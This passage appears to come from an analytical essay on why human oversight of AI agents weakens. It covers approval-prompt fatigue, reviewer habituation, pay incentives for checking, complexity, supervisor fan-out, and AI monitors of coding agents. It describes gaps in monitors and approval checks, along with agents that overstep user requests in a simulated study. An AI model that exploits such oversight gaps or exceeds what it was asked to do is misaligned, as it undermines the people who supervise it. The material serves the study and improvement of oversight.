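There is better evidence that people check more carefully when the stakes are higher, as the rule recommends. One of the developers read and approved every line of code for serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 63.6 percent at unexpected requests, and 30.8 percent at requests at work than at those on personal projects. These are people's descriptions of their own behaviour. Only 47.7 percent said they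 generally read requests carefully, while 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest experiment on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

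Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

Testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. An automated check, which uses a separate AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused, so 110 commands got past both.

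| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers' early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

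Some of the 910 approvals may have been choices rather than lapses. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they stood to lose almost nothing from a wrong approval, and by the checking rule they had little reason to read each prompt. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of how often a bookkeeper would catch a dangerous payment from her own firm's account.

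The decline over a session also fits both readings. Someone who starts with no idea how often prompts are dangerous can reasonably put the chance that the next one is dangerous at about 1 in 7 after five harmless prompts, and about 1 in 52 after 50. A perfectly attentive tester might therefore check less as the session went on because she had come to expect harmless prompts, but fatigue would produce the same decline.

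Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, its customers approve 97 percent of requests to allow a single action and reject 3 percent, but they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated earlier account, puts the approval rate for single actions at 93 percent and says that people stop paying close attention over time.

Careful users can have a high approval rate too. If 99 percent of requests are harmless, a user who reads every word should approve about 99 percent. The comparison with plans is more informative because it suggests that users do object when they understand what they are reviewing and disagree with it. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives once per task, and leaves room for differences of taste. Users may also reject more plans because plans are wrong more often. So the gap between 3 and 39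 percent is consistent with inattention to single actions, but doesn't measure it.

Anthropic published these results while announcing that the automated check would become the default on several of its plans, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. In its earlier, more cautious account, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the company wrote that someone who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people down and that the automated check is better than asking them to approve every few steps. He also points out that the check let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the check's resistance to attacks. The weakness of human approval is the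 less controversial half of the result, although the 13.6 percent figure applies only to this group of testers and this test.

### Why people miss errors they mean to catch

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied lapses of attention by asking observers to watch a pointer move in regular steps around a dial and report its rare double steps. The task was easy, but observers missed more double steps as the two-hour session went on, and much of the decline in detection came in the first half hour. Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. It occurs in people who are trying to do well, so it is a clear case of a lapse.

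Unlike Mackworth's dial, an approval prompt makes the agent stop and wait, so a user cannot fail to notice that there is something to decide. But she can still answer without taking in the content. Salerno and colleagues connect this to *habituation*, the weakening of a response to something a person meets repeatedly, which researchers have also found with computer security warnings. In their survey, 33.6 percent of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. The true share is probably higher, since people who have stopped paying attention may not notice that they have.

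A bookkeeper who watches an agent's trace scroll past is closer to Mackworth's observers. No step requires her to respond, most steps are correct, and she has to notice the incorrect ones without being prompted.

The rarity of targets causes a separate problem, which can affect even a rested person at the start of the day. In laboratory searches of simulated baggage scans, people miss a much larger share of weapons when weapons are rare, even though the weapons are just as visible. The two main reasons are that searchers who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner, and that they come to need stronger evidence before reporting a target because most suspicious shapes they have seen were harmless. Naito applies this finding to AI, arguing that as errors become rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain.

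This complicates the checking rule, which treats *q* and *d* as independent. Suppose the agent improves from one error in 100 to one in 1,000, and the bookkeeper's chance of finding an error falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because she has grown used to finding nothing. The error rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level, but the value of each check falls to a twentieth.

People might catch a different share of errors when errors are rare, and an experiment with frequent errors offers a comparison. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve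 every action blocked 59.6 percent of these oversteps.

That is more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Rarity may explain part of the gap, since unwanted actions made up 39 percent of the day in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers each met a single dangerous command. But the two experiments also had different participants, tasks and kinds of action. Buying a lounge pass, for example, is easier to picture than the effect of a technical command. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap is due to rarity.

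Yan's results also show that not every approval is due to inattention. The 34 participants approved 30 unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven public posts announcing that the user was travelling. Many of them presumably read about the call and thought it was a good idea. The experiment still counts these approvals as failures to block, because the user had not asked for the call.

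With automation bias, a supervisor may accept the system's output even when she is alert and the evidence of an error is plainly visible. Suppose the agent reports "no duplicates found" while two payments of $4,800 to the same supplier appear on the bookkeeper's screen. If she had seen the payments without the message, she would have investigated. The message makes her treat the question as settled, so she either doesn't look at the payments or finds an innocent explanation for them.

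Trusting a system can be reasonable. If the agent's duplicate search is right 999 times in 1,000, she is usually wise to rely on it, despite the rare error. Her trust becomes bias when she gives the agent's message more weight than its record justifies, or ignores evidence against it that she has already seen. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of automation bias in the developers who trusted agents in unfamiliar areas. One of those developers said he didn't know the software library and had to trust the model. He had no evidence against the agent's output, so his case looks more like dependence through ignorance than bias in the strict sense.

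People can also give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues found with their fact-checkers. A supervisor may therefore overrule the system when it is right and, on another item, accept its mistake because a confident prediction led her to stop thinking.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

In an experiment, researchers can plant an error and count how many people catch it. In ordinary work nobody knows where all the errors are, so it is hard to tell a reasonable choice from a lapse. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart using records from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. Together, these people made 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

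The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in their later ones. Between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and reviewers with larger increases in approval rate tended to have larger drops in comments.

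Yu and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for the rise in approvals. The proposed changes did not get smaller, so the later ones were probably not much easier to review. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same code projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise was linked much more to each reviewer's experience than to the date. This counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved, because better agents would have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike.

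Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits habituation better than well-founded trust. They argue mainly that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. Under the checking rule, however, a reviewer should inspect less if *q* falls or she learns that it is lower than she feared, because a check is then worth less. Fewer comments could also mean that reviewers found fewer faults. The study had no direct measure of code quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved.

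The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because proposals waited longer in queues, not because reviewers spent longer reading them. The increase does little to show whether a reviewer with a backlog is choosing to spend her limited time elsewhere or is too tired to read properly.

A more decisive test would raise the stakes, for example by giving reviewers a change they know affects a payment system. If they catch the kind of planted errors they used to miss, they had been choosing to check lightly. If they still miss them, the problem is attention or knowledge. Managers who skip this test may pick the wrong remedy, such as a bonus for someone who is already trying as hard as she can, or a rest break for someone who has sensibly decided that the check isn't worth making.

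### Attention costs more as AI improves

The bookkeeper's reasons for checking may differ from her employer's. If a missed error costs the firm $10,000 but leads only to an awkward conversation for her, she and the firm will reach different answers using the same rule. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have studied how to close this gap with pay. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, which they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

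Suppose the firm cannot see whether the bookkeeper checks, so it pays her a bonus *R* for each invoice that turns out correct. She earns the bonus with probability 1 − *q* if she approves without looking, and 1 − *q*(1 − *d*) if she checks. Checking therefore raises her expected bonus by *q* × *d* × *R*, and under the checking rule she will check only if that exceeds *c*.

If the agent errs once in 100 invoices, a check takes one minute and *d* = 0.8, the bonus has to be worth at least 125 minutes of her time. If the agent errs once in 1,000, the bonus has to be worth at least 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours. No firm would pay that much for a one-minute check, and it would owe her the bonus for almost every invoice, including the ones she never looked at, because nearly all of them are correct anyway.

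Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result, of which they regard Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, and workers care only about their average earnings and effort, then the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*q*. This holds even if the firm checks only a random sample of outputs and pays for the correct ones in that sample. Nonlinear schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a set level of overall accuracy, might slow this growth. But as long as pay depends only on whether the output was correct, the amount needed still rises without limit as *q* approaches zero. They propose planting known errors and paying people for catching them, so that the reward depends on something the firm controls.

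The result depends on two assumptions that do not always hold. One is that pay cannot fall below zero, so the firm cannot fine anyone. If it could fine the bookkeeper slightly more than 1,250 minutes' pay for each error she missed, she would check every invoice. The firm would need to pay her only about 1.25 minutes' wages per invoice to cover the minute of checking and the occasional fine for an error she missed despite looking. Employers can seldom impose such a fine, but the risk of losing a job or a licence has a similar effect.

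The model also leaves out any motive for workers other than earning pay and avoiding effort. Many bookkeepers would check an invoice because they take pride in accurate books. Knowledge at Wharton doubts that professional norms alone can sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That seems plausible for someone checking thousands of routine items, but less so for a surgeon or pilot who would have to live with the consequences.

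In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection can get quite high, especially as AI gets better. A firm that finds the price too high can delay adopting the system, or rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures. It may even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Knowledge at Wharton recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. This concentrates errors in a few places where *q* is high enough to make checking worthwhile under the rule.

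Higher pay can only make workers more willing to check. Bastani and Cachon's argument concerns workers who could check well but decide it isn't worth the effort. Even if a firm paid them enough to change their minds, they would still be more likely to miss things they rarely see.

A better agent with a less attentive supervisor may still be an improvement. If the agent makes one error in 100 invoices and the supervisor catches 80 percent of them, one invoice in 500 goes through wrong. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 and the supervisor catches only 13.6 percent, about one invoice in 1,160 does. The firm is better off unless the remaining errors are more expensive, or it uses the better agent to process many more invoices. At about 2.3 times the old volume, it would let through as many errors as before.

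## Why complexity makes performance harder to monitor

The checking rule treats an invoice as one item that is right or wrong, and assumes that every check takes the same effort. But an agent that handles an invoice in 40 steps can fail at any of them, or take 40 reasonable steps that together produce a bad payment. The effort needed for a thorough check therefore depends on how many parts the work has and how they affect one another.

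### What makes a system complex

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) roughly defines a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Even someone who knows all the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to infer how the whole behaves. Simon attributed this difficulty to the computation required, as in chess, rather than to anything mysterious.

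By this definition, a large system is not necessarily complex. A bookkeeper can check each of 10,000 unrelated invoices separately. Ten invoices are more complex than that if they fall under a contract whose discount depends on the year's total orders, because the right price on each depends on the others.

Cognitive scientists who study complex problem solving define complexity from the point of view of the person facing it. *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems* (Eiband, 2019) applies this definition to products such as Netflix and Google Maps. Such systems have many linked variables, hide the dependencies between them, change over time, and serve goals that users have not clearly defined. One example is a fitness app that builds a training plan from the user's profile, past workouts and other people's data. The user cannot see how the app produced the plan, and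 may have only a vague goal, such as building muscle.

The invoice agent has all four features, and each makes monitoring harder. Because the variables are linked, the bookkeeper cannot judge a tax code without knowing what the firm bought. Because the dependencies are hidden, she may not know which other fields to check. Changes in suppliers, tax rules or the model can make last month's checks out of date. And if the owner wants to pay bills promptly but also keep cash in the bank, the bookkeeper has no clear standard for a satisfactory payment date.

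### Forty steps and 780 pairs

If each of the agent's 40 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the probability that all 40 succeed is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. About 20 of the day's 60 invoices would then contain at least one wrong step. For 99 percent of invoices to be free of wrong steps, each step could fail only about once in 4,000 attempts.

Real failures are not independent. If they cluster on a few badly scanned invoices, more than 67 percent of invoices will be processed without errors. A later step may also catch an earlier mistake, such as a misread amount that does not match the purchase order. The calculation shows how quickly small failure rates add up, but it does not predict how often a particular agent fails.

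It also leaves out problems that arise only when steps combine. For example, one step might convert a foreign invoice into dollars and pass the amount to a payment tool that converts it again. Each step works correctly by itself, but the payment is wrong. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study of this kind of failure by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer based on companies' public disclosures. In one problem they found, a monitor scores a coding agent's session after it ends, while a human reviewer approves the agent's changes. Even if the monitor and the reviewer both work properly, the monitor's warning can arrive after a change has gone into the code.

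Forty steps form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, and the steps in any pair might interact. Most don't, and an experienced bookkeeper can dismiss many pairs at once. But someone who doesn't know which pairs matter has to consider all 780, as well as 9,880 groups of three.

### Systems that divide into modules

Simon thought people can understand many complex systems because those systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning their parts interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them. He illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

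Simon drew two general propositions from this work. In the short run, each module behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, as a room is affected by the average temperature next door and not by the temperature of any one cubicle. An observer who waits a few hours can therefore use one thermometer per room instead of one per cubicle.

If the invoice agent's 40 steps form eight modules of five, each module contains 10 pairs of steps, for 80 in all. The modules form another 28 pairs with one another, which brings the total to 108. Grouping steps into modules removes more pairs as the number of steps grows.

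| | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every step succeeds, at 99 percent each | 67% | 45% |
| Pairs to consider if any two steps may interact | 780 | 3,160 |
| Pairs to consider with modules of five steps | 108 | 280 |

Modules also let a supervisor check one part of a process at a time. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial is faulty and clicks at its correct setting, he needs only about 500. Similarly, a bookkeeper who can confirm the supplier before turning to the price can check the steps separately, whereas testing only the final payment gives her a single signal about all 40 steps.

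Modules also limit the damage from interruptions. In Simon's parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he answers the phone, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. A bookkeeper who has to keep a whole chain of steps in mind is in Tempus's position. With the same chance of interruption per step, she has a 67 percent chance of finishing 40 steps undisturbed and a 95 percent chance of finishing a module of five.

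It is unclear how far AI agents have this structure. Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature but very rare among all imaginable systems. He warned that complex systems without this structure may escape our understanding, because analysing them would be "beyond our capacities of memory or computation."

An agent built on a language model is only partly modular. The trace may list its steps separately, but the model usually works from the text of the earlier steps, so a wrong assumption at step 3 can affect everything after it. The same model often carries out every step, so one gap in its knowledge can cause several mistakes. The task itself also creates strong links between some distant steps, as when the supplier chosen at step 8 determines who gets paid at step 40.

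Other links form slowly. According to Help Net Security, code, tests and documentation written by agents accumulate in a company's codebase. Agents then consult that codebase for their next task, and reviewers use it to judge what is normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, it can end up in the tests that should expose it. The figure of 108 pairs is therefore a favourable case that holds only if an agent's modules pass little to one another beyond a result that somebody can check.

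### The argument that checking falls behind

The case for expecting complexity to outrun supervision has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The effort needed to check a system's behaviour grows with the number of its parts and links.
2. The output alone does not reveal how well the system performed.
3. A supervisor's capacity for checking does not grow with the system.
4. Therefore, as the system becomes more complex, the supervisor checks a smaller share of its behaviour.

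The conclusion applies to a supervisor who has no spare time, since one with spare hours could check some of the added behaviour. It concerns the share of behaviour she checks, which can fall even while the number of harmful errors falls.

Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that direct supervision becomes impossible because autonomous systems act faster than people can react and often make decisions that are difficult to understand. These premises do not support that conclusion. An approval prompt makes even a very fast agent wait, so a bookkeeper can still examine one chosen payment. Liu and Xu themselves want mandatory human supervision of moderate-risk tasks and human decisions on high-risk ones, which would be pointless if people could not supervise at all.

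### Sampling instead of reading every step

One objection to the first premise is that a supervisor need not inspect parts and links. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews a system's results over days or weeks and recalibrates or retrains it. The bookkeeper can do a little systemic oversight by comparing each supplier's monthly statement with what the agent paid. This can expose a duplicate payment without her reading any of the agent's steps, and it takes no longer if the number of steps grows from 40 to 80.

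Random samples also save effort. If she thoroughly checks 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. This is true whether the agent handled 3,000 invoices or 300,000. So she can estimate the agent's average performance quite well by checking a small share of its work.

Sampling works less well for rare errors. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 thorough checks without finding an error. At ten a day, that would take 300 working days, during which the vendor might change the model. Sampling also reveals only the errors she can recognise, and it does not stop bad payments outside the sample. The first premise therefore holds for catching individual errors and finding rare combinations, but is much weaker for estimating how often common errors occur.

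### Cars and engines

One objection to the second premise is that people drive cars safely without knowing how engines work, so supervisors may not need to know how an agent works either. Drivers judge a car by what it does. They can feel within seconds whether it starts, turns and stops, and many engine faults produce a noise, a warning light or a loss of power. Like the observer in Simon's building, a driver can use a few readings in place of hundreds.

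Some AI outputs are easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a generated logo spells the firm's name correctly. An invoice agent's output is harder to judge, because a payment can be right even if the agent never searched for duplicates. The bookkeeper would see nothing wrong until a duplicate came in. The output can also be wrong but look right, as when the agent in the law-firm exercise reported that the accounts agreed.

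Cars also have hidden faults. A driver cannot tell from an ordinary journey whether the airbag would inflate in a crash, so she relies on engineers who crash test cars of the same model, and on recalls of defective ones. Those tests are informative because cars of one model are built alike and their airbags all have the same job. An AI agent deals with different contracts, suppliers and instructions at every firm, so a test at one firm may reveal much less about how it will perform at another.

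*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a user may receive only a concise result after an agent has taken many steps and drawn on several data sources, and this summary can hide the decisive action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents for clearly visible controls. Monitoring traces were clear in 37 of them, the points at which a person or rule could stop the agent were clear in six, and the independence of whoever validated the result was clear in four. The sample is not representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in detail, and developers may have controls that they do not publish. But a buyer relying on public documents of this kind would often be unable to tell whether anyone independent had validated the agent's results.

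So the second premise is false for cars in everyday driving and for some uses of AI. It holds when good and bad work look the same on delivery, or when the consequences take months to appear.

### Better systems and longer jobs

Another reply is that better systems make fewer errors, so it matters less if people check a smaller share of the systems' work. This doesn't refute the argument's premises, but it makes the conclusion less worrying, at least while the systems keep doing the same job.

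But people tend to give better systems more to do. Suppose the chance that a step fails drops from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the firm then gives the agent jobs of 400 steps instead of 40. Each job still has about a 67 percent chance of containing no wrong step, so the firm gets ten times as much work for each spoiled job. But whoever looks for the mistake has ten times as many steps to search, and 79,800 pairs of steps instead of 780. The supervisor's task gets easier only if reliability grows faster than the amount of work she has to supervise.

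According to a letter from the leaders of the UK government's AI Security Institute to the British prime minister, the average OpenAI researcher manages agent work equivalent to almost six eight-hour days every day, up from about half a day early in 2026. The letter was published on 30 November 2026 and reported by Inc. Russia. Even a researcher who spent all eight hours on supervision would have only about 80 minutes to check each day's worth of agent work. Much of the letter's data comes from the developers' own estimates, and a day's worth of simple work may need far less than 80 minutes of checking. Still, the amount of work per researcher grew roughly twelvefold within a year, with no matching increase in working hours.

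### How many agents one person can supervise

Roboticists measure how widely a person can divide her attention by *fan-out*, the number of robots she can effectively control. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) gives a formula for it.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is the average time a robot can work alone before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* is the average time a person needs to bring it back to peak performance. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to a number of other robots equal to neglect time divided by interaction time. Adding the first robot gives the total number that one person can manage.

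If an invoice agent can work alone for 12 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs three minutes of the bookkeeper's time (its interaction time), her fan-out, the number of agents she can manage, is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. Complexity can shorten the neglect time and lengthen the interaction time. For example, Crandall and colleagues expect a robot in a cluttered space with many branching paths to need attention sooner. If more complicated invoices cut the neglect time to six minutes and raise the interaction time to four, fan-out falls to 2.5, so she can manage only two agents.

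Fan-out also depends on the performance threshold. A supervisor who demands better work has to return to each robot sooner and can therefore manage fewer of them. The threshold corresponds to Simon's aspiration level, and a claim that someone can run ten agents means little without a stated standard for the work.

Measured values of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early simulation by Dan Olsen and a colleague that found diminishing returns after about eight robots, but it also reports that some tasks have no such plateau. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not.

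#### Time spent waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that a person responds the moment a robot needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding two kinds of delay to the denominator. A robot may have to wait while the person helps another robot, or because she has not noticed that it needs help.

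Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the bookkeeper's agents wait three minutes on average before she attends to them, her fan-out falls from 5 to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute missions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and the other with 13. In the busier mission, drones waited longer in queues and longer for an operator to notice a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter mission and 72 percent in the busier one. Adding waiting to the formula lowered the predicted limit for the busier mission by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much help the software gave.

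The 36 percent drop occurred with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Automation reduced the problem but did not remove it. A less automated version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. This extra information made supervision worse, because operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the result still shows how a supervisor can fall behind when no queue is visible.

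*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which older fan-out models overestimated how many robots one person can manage. It divides neglect time into how long the robot can work alone and how the supervisor chooses to distribute her attention. A robot that can work alone for an hour adds little capacity if its supervisor checks on it every two minutes, and leaving a robot for much longer than it can work alone does harm. In the experiments, how well the two matched determined how many robots a person could manage.

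#### Experiments with several robots

Some tasks leave a human operator with plenty of spare time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a robot needed human help while learning to handle objects. With a test tube, it needed 42 seconds of intervention in a 1,365-second run. Ten such robots would take up 30.8 percent of one operator's time, and ten robots on the easiest task only 8.5 percent. These estimates are based on a single robot, and an average doesn't show how often several would need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. An operator would get close to that level with about 22 test-tube robots, fewer than the 32 that simple division suggests she could handle.

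*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which one person did guide several robots at once. The operator helped simulated or physical robots reach objects through clutter, either one or four at a time. Guiding four at once cut the longest possible session for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often. This may be an excellent trade for a warehouse, but a firm paying invoices might not accept the lower success rate.

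Adding robots can also put more strain on the person. *From One to Many* (2024) varied the number of active robots in a swarm and found that people's emotional arousal rose with that number and with session length. Higher arousal does not necessarily mean worse performance, but the result suggests that a supervisor who can handle a large team for ten minutes may find it harder to do so all afternoon.

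One way around the limit is to supervise robots as a group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each needs its own commands, whereas one command to many robots spreads the interaction time among them. However, Perkins found that a person who directs a group is less able to observe and direct each member. The bookkeeper could give one instruction to twenty invoice agents in a minute, but she would know less about what each of them did.

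Fan-out probably overestimates how many office software agents one person can supervise. An operator can see on a map that a drone has strayed into danger, but an agent that records the purchase of a machine as a repair may give no sign of trouble. If the bookkeeper's agents wait two hours on average before she notices a problem, the corrected formula gives 12 ÷ (3 + 120) + 1, or about 1.1 agents. She may have five running and believe she is supervising them all. The formula also assumes that robots do not affect one another's performance, but agents that edit the same ledger do.

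#### Dividing the work among people

A firm can increase its monitoring capacity by hiring more supervisors, even if each person's capacity stays the same. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) recommends dividing a large system into manageable parts and assigning an operator to each. This works best for nearly decomposable systems. Eight clerks with one module each could cover the 80 pairs of steps inside the modules, but someone would still have to watch the 28 links between modules.

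Organisations can easily leave such links unattended. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that one named role at an AI developer could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete. They found nobody in the public record with the job of withdrawing that approval if the audit went badly. Someone inside the company may have had that job, but outsiders could not tell who.

### Using AI to monitor AI

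The third premise concerns human capacity, so it might not apply if a firm has a second AI system review everything the first one does. Such a monitor doesn't get tired, and the firm can run more copies as the work grows. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses a model to review about 99.9 percent of its internal coding agents' traffic, roughly 30 minutes after each session. At Anthropic, where monitoring has several layers, people review about thirty summaries a week.

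Monitoring an AI system requires informative evidence, which may be getting scarcer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term *monitorability* for how well one can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists the system's actions and outputs among the evidence for this. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They found that many of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

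A firm can deal with a long record by adding readers, human or automated, but extra readers help little if the record reveals less about what the system is doing. AISI's finding supports the second premise, that outputs and other visible evidence may not reveal performance, and gives less reason to expect automated monitors to make up for limited human capacity. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) still presents monitors as a core approach to stopping agents before they cause harm, because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. The finding does not show how well a bookkeeper can monitor a commercial invoice agent, since AISI tested frontier models and not that kind of supervision.

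Somebody also has to supervise the monitor. When a developer introduces a new model, the system's behaviour changes at once, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates them. A supervisor who relied on the monitor before the change therefore needs fresh evidence that it works on the new model.

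## Why traces and explanations do not remove the limit

A vendor can try to help a supervisor catch more mistakes by showing her more of what an AI system did, such as the whole trace, a reason for every decision, or a chart of the factors behind a prediction. This will work if the supervisor lacks the information that would expose the mistake, takes it in once it is displayed, and then judges the output better.

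She may well not take it in, because each added line uses up some of the attention that Simon considered scarce.

Often she doesn't lack the information either. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal reasoner who already has an AI system's inputs *X* and its prediction *Ŷ*. Software then computes an explanation *Z* from the two. If *R* is the best expected pay-off anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, they prove that

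*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

An ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation, because she could have worked it out herself. Such explanations can therefore help only people with bounded rationality, by saving them work or pointing them to evidence they would have overlooked. For example, a note that a price comes from an expired contract might save a real bookkeeper half an hour, but it would be useless to an ideal one with the contract on file. The theorem doesn't cover facts from outside the reasoner's records, such as a supplier's reply to the agent's email, which even an ideal reasoner would not already know.

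In experiments, explanations have a poor overall record of helping people. Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions made with AI.

### Practitioners with ready-made charts

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether bounded rationality could account for such disappointing results. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 119 people who worked with machine learning. The participants explored a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then answered five multiple-choice questions about it, including which change to a person's details would reverse the prediction.

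The control group worked in an ordinary programming notebook and had to find or write code to see what influenced the predictions. Two groups received static charts of the most important factors and their effects, one for a model simple enough to read directly and one for a more complicated model. The other two groups had interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google that also let them change a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

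| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Reported effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59.2% |
| Static charts, simple model | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44.2% |
| Static charts, complicated model | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42.4% |
| Microsoft dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 40.9% |
| Google dashboard | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 41.7% |

People with static charts took about a fifth of the control group's time and scored 15 to 17 percentage points lower. Kaur and colleagues describe them as 17 percent less accurate, but the drop was at least a quarter of the control group's score. People with interactive dashboards worked harder than people with charts but did no better, although the researchers had expected the dashboards to encourage more careful thought.

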